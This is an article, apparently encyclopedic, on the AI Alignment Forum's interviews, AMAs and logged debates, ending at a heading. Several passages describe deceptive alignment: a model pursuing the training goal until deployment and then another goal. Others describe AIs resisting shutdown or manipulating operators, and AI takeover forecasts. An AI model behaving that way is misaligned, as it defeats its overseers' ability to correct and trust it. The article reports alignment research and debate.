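# AMAs, interviews and dialogues on the AI Alignment Forum

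## The Alignment Forum and the kinds of discussion it hosts

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend, a problem called alignment. They mostly publish essays, with comments underneath, but the Forum has also carried interviews, question-and-answer threads, chat logs and written conversations between researchers who disagree. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong, a larger public discussion site whose team built and still runs the Forum. A nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, operates both sites.

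### From agent foundations to a wider field

The Forum replaced a narrower site that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, had built around its own research agenda. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced the site's public opening on 18 March, after several months of private use. Many early users came from a closed email group on decision theory, the formal study of how an agent ought to choose. The moderators wanted to keep the discussion mathematical, and their rules, in *Welcome, new contributors!*, made general advances in machine learning, effective altruism, human rationality and "non-technical philosophizing" off-topic.

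Until then, much of this work had appeared on LessWrong. Academics whom MIRI sent there wondered why the same site had posts about polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter, according to *New forum for MIRI research*. In that thread, one commenter criticized the new forum's narrow scope, arguing that safety research would not develop separately from ordinary AI research, and that theory developed without practical systems in mind would be useless until it was nearly complete. A researcher working with MIRI replied that an argument about whether deep learning can learn human values would be on topic, but a report on how deep learning performs at standard tasks would not.

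By 2018 the people running the site had moved some way towards the critics. They gave their reasons for starting again in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*. The old site was hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to get into. Agent foundations, the mathematical approach that gave it its name, was also only one approach among several, and researchers in the others needed to be in the same conversation. The beta opened on 10 July 2018 and the full site on 29 October, by the dates in the EA Forum's entry on it. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and several alignment researchers have taken questions there.)

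At the launch, LessWrong's lead developer, Oliver Habryka (2018), wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that a core goal was to make entry easier for newcomers. Three introductory series would run at about a post a day, and the old forum's content would move to the new one. The team's larger ambition was to give the field one place to talk. In the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, revised in 2021, the team argued that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to build up standards, but that a forum with immediate publication and public voting now looked more promising. By then, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments.

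### Who may write, and why one thread has two comment counts

The FAQ put full membership at 50 to 100 people, the same figure as at the launch. Full members can post and comment without review, and they can promote other people's writing from LessWrong to the Forum. Because they can promote others' work, the team thinks of members more as curators than as authors, and most people with posts on the Forum are not members.

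Non-members can post on LessWrong, where a member or an administrator may promote the piece to the Forum. Since August 2021 they have also been able to submit directly to the Forum. A reviewer decides within three days and gives at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. Meanwhile, the submission appears on LessWrong, where people can reply immediately.

These rules have annoyed people. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a researcher complained of applying three times without an answer, and then being unable to reply to comments on a post they had co-written. The second problem was a bug, which a team member promised to fix, but the team kept membership closed. Almost every researcher they consulted before the launch had refused to take part in an open forum, because open forums are usually bad. They also thought a wholly separate site would never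 have attracted enough regular readers, which is how earlier alignment forums had failed. These seem to me good reasons to keep the bar high and the two sites joined, but they don't answer the researcher's main complaint, that an outsider could only post and wait, which the review queue only partly addresses.

The joined databases also explain why the same thread can have different comment counts on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong. Every comment on the Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong comment appears on the Forum only if a Forum member wrote it or someone approved it. In 2021, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, invited questions in a thread that the Forum's *AMA* page lists with 144 comments and LessWrong's *AMA* page lists with 197. The other 53 comments appear only on LessWrong. The thread that closed MIRI's 2021 conversations has 100 comments on the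 Forum and 199 on LessWrong. Each site also keeps its own vote score, and Christiano's thread has 50 points on one and 117 on the other.

### What an essay with comments does poorly

By the FAQ's rule of thumb, something belongs on the Forum if a researcher would bring it up with a colleague in the lab or with someone at a workshop. That standard is based on conversation, and an essay is a poor substitute for conversation.

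When the LessWrong team introduced dialogues in 2023, they pointed out that essayists have to guess what their readers need, since some need the basic argument and others want the answer to one specific objection. In *Announcing Dialogues*, they described posts as monologues and comment sections as places where everyone talks to everyone, and suggested that explaining a view to one particular person is easier than explaining it to everyone.

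Essays also show a view only after its author has tidied it up. A researcher with a strong hunch but no argument for it will usually leave the hunch out, even if it drives the conclusion. Disagreements in comments tend to lapse because neither the objector nor the author has to continue the exchange, and an objection that a non-member posts on LessWrong may never reach the Forum.

People wanted informal discussion on the forum from the start. The team asked people invited to the 2018 beta how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale where 4 meant once every week or two and 5 meant a third of everything they saw. Informal discussion of research methods, background assumptions and reasons for pursuing one agenda over another scored 4.1, just behind new machine-learning research at 4.2 and theoretical research at 4.4. Typical forecasting of when advanced AI will arrive scored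 only 2.2. The survey had just 34 respondents, all from this invited group, so it mainly shows what the early regulars wanted.

### Four formats

An interview transcript is the text of a recorded conversation, posted so that readers can comment and the guest can reply. An AMA ("ask me anything") is a post whose author invites questions in the comments and answers them over a stated period. A conversation log is a private chat that the participants later published with light editing. A Dialogue, with a capital D, is a LessWrong post type introduced in 2023 in which a few invited people write to each other in a shared document.

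| Format | Who asks | Who may join | Live or delayed | Editing | Who can correct the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview transcript | The interviewer | Host and guest; readers comment afterwards | Live speech, published later | Usually light, for clarity | The host, sometimes after the guest has checked it |
| AMA | Any reader | Anyone on LessWrong | Delayed, over a day or more | No central editor | Each writer, for their own comments |
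| Conversation log | The participants, of each other | Invited people; readers comment afterwards | Mostly live typing, published later | Little | Whoever prepares the log for posting |
| Dialogue | The participants, of each other | A few invited people; readers comment afterwards | Either | The participants revise as they write | The participants |

Each format addresses a weakness of the essay but has one of its own. In an AMA, strangers can ask questions the author would never have thought to answer, but one person has to handle them all. Christiano promised at least a day of answers in *AMA*, and nobody could expect him to follow every thread to its end. An interviewer can press a single point for ten minutes, though only on subjects the interviewer thinks to raise. Logs are the best record of how an argument went. MIRI's organisers described theirs, in *AI views and disagreements AMA*,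 as "almost entirely raw and unedited", which makes them good evidence but hard to read. Dialogues lose some of that rawness because they give the participants time to think.

All of these differ from the invented conversation, an old device that is popular on both sites. LessWrong's *Dialogue (format)* tag mostly covers invented conversations, which its editors define as fictional talk between characters who hold different views. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* is one example. Such pieces can explain an idea very well, but one author writes both sides, so the opponent's arguments are limited by that author's understanding of the opposition and aren't evidence of what a real critic would reply.

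### Precursors

According to the EA Forum's *Ask Me Anything* page, the AMA format came from Reddit, where people offer to answer strangers' questions in a section called IAmA. LessWrong users adopted it years before the Alignment Forum existed. One early thread, which drew 636 comments, invited readers to question any LessWronger who volunteered. MIRI's staff later took questions as a group on the EA Forum in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, where they could endorse and add to each other's answers.

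The closest model for interviews is a series that AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, conducted in 2019 to hear from relatively hopeful researchers. Bergal (2019) called the series an "AI optimism project" in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*. AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, on 6 August. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* opens with a summary, followed by the transcript, lightly edited for concision and clarity.

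Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even with no extra effort from those already worried about the far future. He called the estimate extremely rough. His main reason concerned takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He thought a slow takeoff was much more likely than a fast one and would produce smaller failures before fatal ones. He expected researchers to fix the causes of those failures instead of patching the symptoms, and cited the amount of research that followed once people noticed that AI systems were unfair. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, asked about failures that nobody recognises, such as a system that deceives its makers. Shah replied that he would be surprised if deception led to extinction without having shown up earlier in a milder case, but he admitted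 that he had not worked out why other people's intuitions differed.

His second reason was that more capable systems would be easier to understand, because they would learn concepts that people also use, such as objects, agents and deception. He imagined researchers finding a part of a network that detects whether one person is trying to deceive another. When asked why a system would not skip human concepts and go straight to better ones, he said that it would eventually move on to better ones, but would probably learn ours first. He conceded that this was closer to raw intuition than to an argument.

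The third reason concerns a picture behind many classic arguments for AI risk, in which a system has two separable parts, a goal and an intelligence that can pursue any goal put into it. If the goal is slightly wrong, the intelligence pursues it to disaster. Shah thought this was a poor model of trained systems, which pick up a jumble of habits that happened to earn reward. He expected that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level ability), if it came soon by current methods, would probably be a "mesa-optimizer", a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. That possibility creates the inner alignment problem, which is how to make a trained model pursue the objective it was trained on and not some other one. But he thought a mesa-optimizer's goals would be as hard to separate from its intelligence as a person's are. When Robert Long, another interviewer,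 asked why any of this made AI safer, Shah said he didn't know that it did, only that it made him less confident in the original arguments. In an essay, he would probably have made a cleaner claim, and readers would have had more trouble seeing how little it supported.

He also gave his timelines, meaning his forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. He put the chance of AGI within two decades at about 50%, but was very uncertain.

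The comments on LessWrong clarified what the 90% meant. A reader pointed out that people were describing it in at least three very different ways, as the chance that things go well, that AI is safe, and that AI does not cause extinction by optimising against humans. Shah chose the last as the best description, and said that on another day he might have answered 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. The transcript already had a note, added at his request after the conversation, limiting the discussion to systems that pursue goals other than our own. Another commenter asked for the audio. AI Impacts refused because it had not planned to publish the interviews when it held them and wanted guests to be able to edit what they had said.

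One researcher replied in the comments by posting a private Slack chat with Shah about the interview. The researcher thought the third reason supported the opposite conclusion, because if goals and intelligence are separate, engineers can replace a bad goal with a better one, whereas a jumble is harder to inspect or repair. Shah answered that he was disputing a different step, the assumption that the systems people build will optimise an objective at all. His answer does not address the researcher's point, which is a real objection to his inference that a jumble would be easier to correct.

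Three months later Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, held an AMA on the EA Forum and set aside 19 November 2019 to answer questions. He spoke for himself, did not run his replies past colleagues, and warned that much of his technical work was secret, though he could be candid about his reasons. Asked what would persuade him that more safety work was unnecessary, he instead discussed what would make it less valuable than other work. He said he would probably be doing something else if he put the chance of AGI within 50 years below 30%. Other commenters took a question about MIRI's decision theory further than he did, debating whether philosophers, who ask what makes a choice rational, and AI researchers, who ask what procedure to build into a machine, actually disagreed.

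## Interview transcripts and AMAs, 2020 to 2022

Five months after his AMA, Shlegeris joined Shah on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The host, Lucas Perry, discussed with them Shah's review of alignment research from 2018 and 2019. The transcript appeared on the Forum in April 2020 and drew 21 comments, the most of any transcript on the Forum's *Interviews* page.

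The guests disagreed from the start, when Shah presented a traditional argument for AI risk and Shlegeris complained that he was presenting it just to refute it. The argument relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices follow a few reasonable rules acts as if they were maximising the expected value of some numerical score. According to the argument, powerful AI would therefore pursue a goal, and would seek resources and resist being switched off. Shah objected that the theorem rules out almost no behaviour, because if the score can depend on the whole history of the universe, even a robot that twitches forever is maximising some score. Both men still thought the worry behind the argument was sound.

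They disagreed more about whether people would make sacrifices for safety. Shah thought the world handled high-stakes problems fairly well and gave biosecurity as an example. Shlegeris answered that if the world handled AI only as well as biosecurity, we would not be okay. Perry changed the subject, and both said they wanted to continue off the air. In the comments, Shah admitted that he had put his point badly. He was impressed that research on dangerous pathogens had never caused a catastrophic accident, assuming that COVID had a natural origin, but he didn't think biosecurity was as good as it should be.

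Shah gave a 95% chance of a gradual takeoff if AGI came within a couple of decades. Shlegeris said 70%, and warned that another hour's thought might change his mind. Shah's median date for AGI was about 2050, and Shlegeris's was about 2040.

### An argument about impact

Only a few minutes of the podcast were about impact measures, which penalise an AI for changing the world too much, in the hope of preventing a catastrophe even if the AI has the wrong goal. Shlegeris expected that an AI would either get around any such penalty or become useless because of it. Shah was less sure, but he said that under the current definition of power, an agent with extremely good beliefs never gains or loses power.

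Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that this was a mistake, and Shah posted a correction. He had used "power" to mean how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. An agent can foresee everything and still lose power by doing something irreversible. Shah had confused power with impact as Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, described it in the series *Reframing Impact*. In Shah's reading, an event has an impact on you if it changes how well you expect to achieve your actual goals. If you already foresee everything and act optimally, nothing changes that expectation, so nothing has an impact on you. Shah said this made him slightly more pessimistic about other impact measures too.

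Krakovna disagreed with that inference. Turner's concept was a change in my ability to get what I want, and it did not say what to measure the change against. Shah had compared the present with the moment before. She proposed comparing the AI's action with doing nothing:

Impact(s, a) = |E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, noop)]|

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is an action the AI might take, and *noop* is no action. *V* is how well the human can do afterwards, and *E* means the average over possible outcomes. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a benefit counts as much as a harm of the same size. On this measure, an AI's action can have an impact on a person even if they expected it.

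She illustrated the difference with a bus ride in which one passenger steps on your foot and another steals your wallet. If you compare your state after the ride with your state before you boarded, the impact includes both the foot and the wallet. To find the first passenger's impact, you instead compare what happened with what would have happened if that passenger had done nothing and the thief had still taken your wallet. She argued that a penalty on an AI should use the second comparison, because the AI shouldn't be penalized for harms that others cause.

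Shah preferred to compare an action with what the human expected the agent to do, rather than with the agent doing nothing. Both comparisons give the same result on the bus, because you don't expect a particular passenger to step on your foot, but they give different results on the road. If other drivers did nothing, they would all be comatose at the wheel, and there would be crashes and a huge traffic jam. Compared with that, everyone who drives normally has an enormous impact on you. Compared with what you expected, normal driving has almost no impact, and a driver who really does fall comatose has a lot.

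Krakovna accepted that her step-by-step version had problems and suggested imagining that the other drivers had never left their garages. Shah replied that the roads would then always be empty, and you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 mph. Krakovna pointed out that his own baseline also required imagining a world that didn't happen, and that people's expectations are vague and sometimes contradictory. Shah agreed that nobody could easily turn his baseline into code. He was explaining what people call impactful, and had no strong view about which baseline would best prevent a catastrophe.

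He did concede Krakovna's main point in an edit to his correction, writing that she had convinced him to put less weight on intuitions from *Reframing Impact*, because it takes the perspective of someone things happen to. An impact penalty, however, has to deal with what an AI does to other people.

The commenters found no baseline that worked, but they did separate two questions that the podcast had conflated: what people experience as impact, and what an AI should be penalized for. One commenter changed his mind. Turner, who also commented, shared the pessimism about using impact measures on advanced AI, but he kept getting surprising results from the research and thought it was clearing up confusion about why agents seek power.

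### Hubinger on inner and outer alignment

Perry's next interview on the Forum's list is the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (July 2020). Hubinger, then at MIRI, distinguished inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue its training objective, from outer alignment, the question of whether that objective would be good if a system really pursued it.

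During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that the network scores better on examples. The network is not given the scoring rule. Suppose you train a network on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit, and then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere else. It might get lost, or it might find the exit. It might also navigate expertly to the arrow, since going to the arrow and going to the exit earned the same score in training. Hubinger worried most about this last case, in which the network's skill carries over to the new mazes but the intended goal does not.

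A more capable network might know that it is in training. If it wanted arrows, it could go to the exit during training, so that training wouldn't change its goal, and then chase arrows after deployment. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment. He thought training might produce it more easily than honest obedience. An obedient model needs an accurate internal pointer to what its makers want, and if the pointer is slightly off, the model will pursue the wrong thing. A deceptive model already has a reason to keep working out what the training rewards. Hubinger acknowledged, though, that researchers didn't really understand what was going on inside their models.

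He also wanted safe methods to be competitive, since a safe system that nobody builds doesn't help. Training competitiveness is whether a team that is ahead could build the system without losing its lead, and performance competitiveness is how much the finished system can do.

Hubinger then assessed three proposals. In imitative amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model, so that ideally it approximates a huge tree of people consulting one another. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In microscope AI, a model learns only to predict data, and people look inside it to find out what it has learned, then make the decisions themselves.

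| Proposal | Outer alignment | Inner alignment | Training competitiveness | Performance competitiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitative amplification | Good if the tree of people can be trusted | An overseer inspects the model and penalises long-term aims | Promising, because it resembles language-model training, but human data may be hard to get | Depends on whether hard questions break down into easier ones |
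| Debate | Less certain, because a persuasive falsehood might win | Models can expose each other's aims, but may learn to hide their own | Promising, because self-play worked well in games, but human data is again a problem | Only answers questions |
| Microscope AI | Prediction isn't a good goal in itself, but may be harmless | The model must predict without pursuing goals | Good, because companies already train strong predictors | Suits slow decisions, but not running a factory in real time |

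He was probably most optimistic about amplification, which was also the proposal he worked on most. But the three proposals are less independent than they look. Each needs people or models to read a network's inner workings, so they could all fail if that turned out to be impossible.

Perry's lack of technical background was useful here. He summarised the model as trying to minimise its error, which an expert host might not have said, and Hubinger stopped him because he was arguing against that assumption. The transcript drew only four comments on the Forum, but one cleared up a misunderstanding. Perry had suggested passing assessments of competitiveness to "high power decision makers" who would set strategy for AI companies, and Hubinger had agreed. When a reader asked Hubinger about this, it turned out he had misheard the question.

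### Christiano takes eighty questions

Christiano had just left OpenAI to start the Alignment Research Center when he announced an AMA on the AI Alignment Forum, scheduled for Friday 30 April and Saturday 1 May 2021. By the time he started answering, there were about 80 questions, on topics ranging from neural networks to why evil exists. He vaguely hoped to write something for each of them but left at least one unanswered, about who his best critic was.

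Someone asked Christiano why he and several others had left OpenAI at around the same time. He said he mainly wanted to do more theoretical work, and would probably have left sooner if a colleague's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team. The timing was not a complete coincidence, he said, because many of the people he talked to there had left, which made staying less valuable. The upheaval also made it feel like a good time to change the team's management, though he added that this might be a rationalisation. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied alignment work. By November 2026 he was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

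Another reader asked which important ideas in the field nobody had written up. Christiano had a backlog of his own, including the idea that researchers should separate the methods for aligning an AI from the question of whose values it should have, a position he found surprisingly controversial. He also said that researchers who prefer experiments tend to share optimistic intuitions about how alien an AI's knowledge will be, and that these hadn't been written up well either. He thought MIRI had hard-to-articulate reasons for expecting machine learning to produce systems that pursue goals. He apologised that none of this was crisp, but the answer is still useful because readers could learn from it where the undocumented disagreements were.

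Christiano gave his longest set of forecasts in reply to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued that humanity might lose control of its future before AI visibly sped up the economy. Kokotajlo listed six ways this could happen and asked for the probability of each. Christiano gave "maybe 25%" to the first, a fast takeoff, which he defined as the world economy starting to double within a single year before it has completed a doubling over four years. In a slow takeoff, the four-year doubling would finish first, giving people some warning. Christiano described all these numbers as unreliable and made up on the spot.

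When asked for a median date for AGI, he gave 2065 for AI that has the world economy doubling every four years, with perhaps a 25% chance by 2040. He noted that this didn't match what he had said earlier in the thread, and that he was leaving the inconsistency in to show how stable his views were. Another answer implied much shorter timelines, which he attributed mostly to not having thought about it enough.

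Christiano's views have changed a great deal since. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the November 2026 Hinton Lectures, he argued that progress will probably be much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research, and that an out-of-control group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he thinks we should probably slow down now. None of this gives a new date for a four-year doubling of the economy, but we can't assume that 2065 is still his estimate.

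One reader asked him to imagine that, a hundred years on, his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the world, and to say what had happened. He gave five possibilities, in roughly descending order of plausibility. The last was that alignment techniques would bring dangerous AI sooner, perhaps because nobody could build very useful systems without them. He generally felt comfortable with this risk, since he would be a small part of the AI field even if he were trying to speed it up. A commenter objected that if safety researchers understood something about AI that the rest of the field had missed, a few of them could speed up the field a lot.

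The commenter's argument looks stronger now. Elsewhere in the thread, Christiano said reinforcement learning from human feedback was some of the work he was proudest of. In this technique, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answers they prefer. Companies later used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. This doesn't prove that the work did more harm than good, but he probably should have ranked that possibility higher than fifth.

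A LessWrong moderator added the thread to the site's curated list and said they didn't think an AMA had been included before. When a reader asked whether more researchers should hold AMAs, Christiano said that researchers should perhaps spend 5–10% of their time on public communication, and about 1% of that on things like AMAs. For an AMA that took a full day, like his, that came to about one every four years. He guessed that more AMAs would be good, but thought talking to other researchers one to one was far more valuable.

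### Six AMAs, three of them held elsewhere

Few people followed his advice. In November 2025, the AI Alignment Forum's AMA page listed only six posts. The counts below come from that page and the equivalent page on LessWrong.

| AMA | Comments on the Forum | Comments on LessWrong | Where people asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Christiano | 144 | 197 | In the thread |
| MIRI conversations | 100 | 199 | In the thread |
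| Conjecture | 22 | 42 | In the thread |
| Redwood Research | 2 | 2 | Probably the EA Forum |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0 | 0 | The EA Forum |
| Aligned AI | 0 | 0 | Elsewhere, probably the EA Forum |

The zero comment counts are misleading because those posts point to AMAs held elsewhere. Cotra's title mentions the EA Forum, and Aligned AI's is labelled as a link. Redwood's title has no such label, but the post was probably a link too, since it had 56 points and only two comments.

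Ajeya Cotra's thread on the EA Forum has 105 comments. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and had recently drafted a long report on AI timelines. She set aside most of 1 and 2 February 2021 to answer questions. Kokotajlo asked what she would have got wrong if transformative AI arrived in 2025; his own median estimate was then about 2032. She answered that she would have overestimated how large a model it required and underestimated the chance of a very sudden takeoff. He also asked whether research on timelines was worth his time. He called her reply surprisingly helpful, said it nudged him towards writing more blog posts, and soon published a draft he had mentioned to her.

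Cotra also changed her view a little. She had inferred from the slow commercial use of machine learning that most applications wouldn't have been very profitable. The writer Gwern Branwen, whose tweet another reader had brought up, joined the thread to explain that many organisations were too badly run to reorganise around the technology. Cotra agreed that this was a large part of the reason for the slow uptake. A podcast host couldn't have arranged this exchange, because nobody knew in advance that Gwern's tweet would come up.

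Conjecture introduced itself as a new alignment startup in a 2022 AMA posted by Adam Shimi, who had questioned Christiano the year before. The AMA is the latest on the Forum's list and took place shortly after MIRI's group session that March. LessWrong's page also lists a 2023 AMA, in which a former Israeli officer answered questions.

### The questions move to podcasts

Interviews continued, mostly through AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research that Daniel Filan hosts and posts to the Forum. Its episodes have drawn few comments. The thirteen on the Forum's interviews page have 19 comments in total, two fewer than the Shah and Shlegeris transcript alone, and seven of them have none.

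The clearest comparison is between Christiano's AMA, which has 144 comments on the Forum, and his later AXRP episode, which has none. A reader had asked him during the AMA, on Filan's behalf, whether he would like to come on the podcast. Some of the gap is due to format, since an AMA consists of its comments, while a podcast transcript already contains hours of questions and answers. People who listen on their phones may also never open the Forum. The counts show that readers had mostly stopped asking guests questions themselves, but not that they learned less from the podcast.

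A good host can make up for some of that. At the end of the 2020 podcast, Shlegeris wished that someone would write a specific, year-by-year account of how AI might transform the world. A reader of Christiano's AMA asked why so few people had written concrete stories of how AI could go wrong, and he replied that such stories take a long time to write and are almost certain to be wrong, which is demoralising. Kokotajlo later led a team that wrote one, *AI 2027*. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Filan asked Lifland, a member of the team, how far the story merely illustrated their numerical forecasts, a more careful question than most AMAs get.

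Shah's most recent long interview was also a podcast, a conversation of almost three hours with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, but he spoke for himself and not for Google. He and Wiblin recorded the interview on 4 December 2025, and Play Podcasts gives the release date as 2 June 2026, so his answers were six months old when the public heard them. In an AMA they would have appeared the same day. Wiblin mentions in the 80,000 Hours transcript that Shah had sent notes beforehand, which gave Shah some say over the agenda.

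Some of what Shah told Wiblin continues an argument from 2020, when Shlegeris asked him what would make companies put more work into alignment. Shah expected engineers to notice the problems and decide to fix them. Speaking from inside a company, he now describes noticing the problems as the easy part. Google's Gemini model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly break something else. His team knows what it needs to do but can only get a few things done at a time. So he thinks outsiders should treat AI companies as apathetic, even though the companies do care, and give them precise instructions. When Wiblin asked whether the company would therefore struggle to react quickly to a new danger, Shah said it would to some extent, although it can change the filters around a model faster than the model itself.

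He still thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but not the default outcome, and he still expects fairly smooth progress. When Wiblin asked which outside research had helped his team most, he named Redwood Research's work on AI control, which is about how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against you. Shlegeris is one of the researchers behind it.

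## The MIRI conversations of 2021 and the AMA that closed them

In September 2021 MIRI opened a private chat server on Discord and invited researchers from other organisations to argue about AI there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, chatted for hours with Richard Ngo of OpenAI, and later with Christiano, Shah and others. According to MIRI's index, the chats ran from 5 September to late November.

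### How MIRI made the logs

Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the exchanges between Ngo and Yudkowsky. He called a break about every 90 minutes, and other invited people, who were reading along, could comment during the breaks. At one point Soares suspected that Ngo had misunderstood Yudkowsky and asked him to restate the argument. Ngo did, and Soares decided there had been no misunderstanding.

Rob Bensinger edited and posted the series, and Matthew Graves helped with much of the formatting, according to Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations*. They fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, added links, and moved some messages so that replies followed the messages they answered. They cut nothing of substance except the names of people who didn't want to appear. Colours distinguish the main speakers' chat from other people's chat, passages from Google Docs and later comments. The final log, *Shah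 and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), also uses colours for emails and follow-ups. MIRI published the series between November 2021 and March 2022 on its own blog, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum.

The follow-ups are often the most useful part. After the first session, Ngo wrote in a summary that Yudkowsky thought our alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this predicted failure whatever anyone did, when he had only meant that we were far off course at present. Ngo tried "will be very far from adequate", which had the same problem, and then added "on our current trajectory", which Yudkowsky accepted. If Ngo had been writing an essay about Yudkowsky's views instead of talking with him, he might well have published the first version.

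Yudkowsky also criticised his own part in the first session. He had arrived with things he wanted to say and Ngo with questions, and when Yudkowsky reread the log, he thought he had come across as evasive. He suggested that the session would have gone better if both had stated their positions first.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on why alignment is hard

Shah summarised Yudkowsky's argument in the Alignment Newsletter (2022). The argument starts from the premise that people will very probably keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either AI destroys the world, or somebody uses an AI to prevent that before a careless developer causes it. Yudkowsky calls such an intervention a pivotal act. He guessed that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years, and that they would have to act in that time. His example was building tiny self-replicating machines that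 melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He said he didn't plan to do this, and used it only to show how powerful the AI would need to be.

An AI that powerful has to find plans that work in a complicated world, so it must search through possible actions for ones that lead to a particular result. Yudkowsky calls this consequentialism. He thought it was dangerous whether or not the AI had anything like desires. He imagined a malfunctioning time machine, with no mind at all, that produces whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. It would produce outputs that kill its builders if killing them led to more paperclips.

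Yudkowsky expected an AI that was good enough at designing tiny machines to be good at manipulating people as well, unless somebody worked out how to prevent it. He compared building an AI with only the skills its engineers need to building one that can drive red cars but not blue ones. This is possible in principle, but the first AI that training produces that can drive red cars well will almost certainly be able to drive blue cars too. Similarly, human brains evolved through selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and people later used the same brains to build nuclear power plants.

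Soares compared a plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target to explain why such an AI would be hard to correct. To hit the target reliably, the laser has to refocus when there is fog and change direction when there are mirrors. People who try to shut the AI down or change its aims are obstacles like the fog and the mirrors. We want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except us, which Soares considered very unnatural to ask for. According to Yudkowsky, we would also have to get this right on the first try, because one mistake with a sufficiently powerful system kills everyone.

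He asked readers not to call any of this his main argument. He said that people get stuck in different places, and that he says different things to each of them.

Ngo agreed that people would find it very hard to align arbitrarily powerful AIs, but he was more hopeful because he expected AIs to be doing most of the alignment research by then. He thought an AI might understand the world much better than we do without having much drive to change it. His example was GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, which could do some reasoning but hardly pursued goals at all. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 worked by combining huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns, and he doubted that just making such models larger would lead to AGI.

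Ngo then questioned the comparison with humans. Our genes pass on very little of what our parents knew, so each of us has to relearn almost everything, and our ancestors had to do this while surviving in a harsh world. Both conditions pushed humans towards general learning and the pursuit of goals. An AI trained only on mathematics would have had neither pressure. Yudkowsky accepted these facts but not the conclusion, saying that removing five reasons for something to go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain.

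They agreed most about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by memorising patterns and searching very deeply, without becoming dangerous. If such a proof could save the world, he would immediately make that the main line of research, but he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of proofs. He considered scientific work more dangerous because the AI would have to model the real world and perhaps plan experiments in it. Alignment research was more dangerous still, since it involved writing AI code and understanding human psychology in great detail.

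Ngo suggested a safer kind of planner that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be a bit safer, but said it would become the dangerous planner again if it were given the real world as its hypothetical situation. Ngo asked whether training could make an AI spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered that if a designer of tiny machines spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, it would kill them.

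These replies are good if the AI is already powerful enough to design such machines. They are weaker against Ngo's case, which was about timing and required only that AIs become useful for alignment research before they became dangerous. To rule that out, Yudkowsky relied on a deep similarity between different kinds of thinking, which he said he had repeatedly failed to explain. He compared people who tried to avoid the problem to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each refutation with a more complicated design. He thought these people needed homework exercises, but he didn't know which ones to set.

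When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed on 14 September, Ngo argued that Yudkowsky had made related mistakes about consequentialism and about AIs that improve themselves. In the first log, Yudkowsky had already conceded that AI had improved a great deal without improving itself, and that he might have missed something there. Ngo also doubted that consequentialism helped much in predicting what a powerful AI would do. They finished on 4 October, still discussing how far an AI could get with shallow thinking before it needed the deep, general kind.

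In the first log, they had mostly left politics aside. Ngo suggested two pivotal acts that wouldn't need a superhuman engineer. One was to monitor AI projects closely enough for the United States and China to cooperate without fearing a secret race, and the other was to produce evidence frightening enough to make world leaders slow AI down. He predicted that Yudkowsky wouldn't think these were enough, and chose to spend the time on other things. If either would work, the world might not need such a powerful AI, and much of Yudkowsky's argument would no longer apply. According to MIRI's index, Yudkowsky later predicted, on 14 September, that governments wouldn't prepare for AI or coordinate around it, and on 25 September he, Ngo and Carl Shulman, another researcher, discussed how the United States and China might coordinate.

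### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

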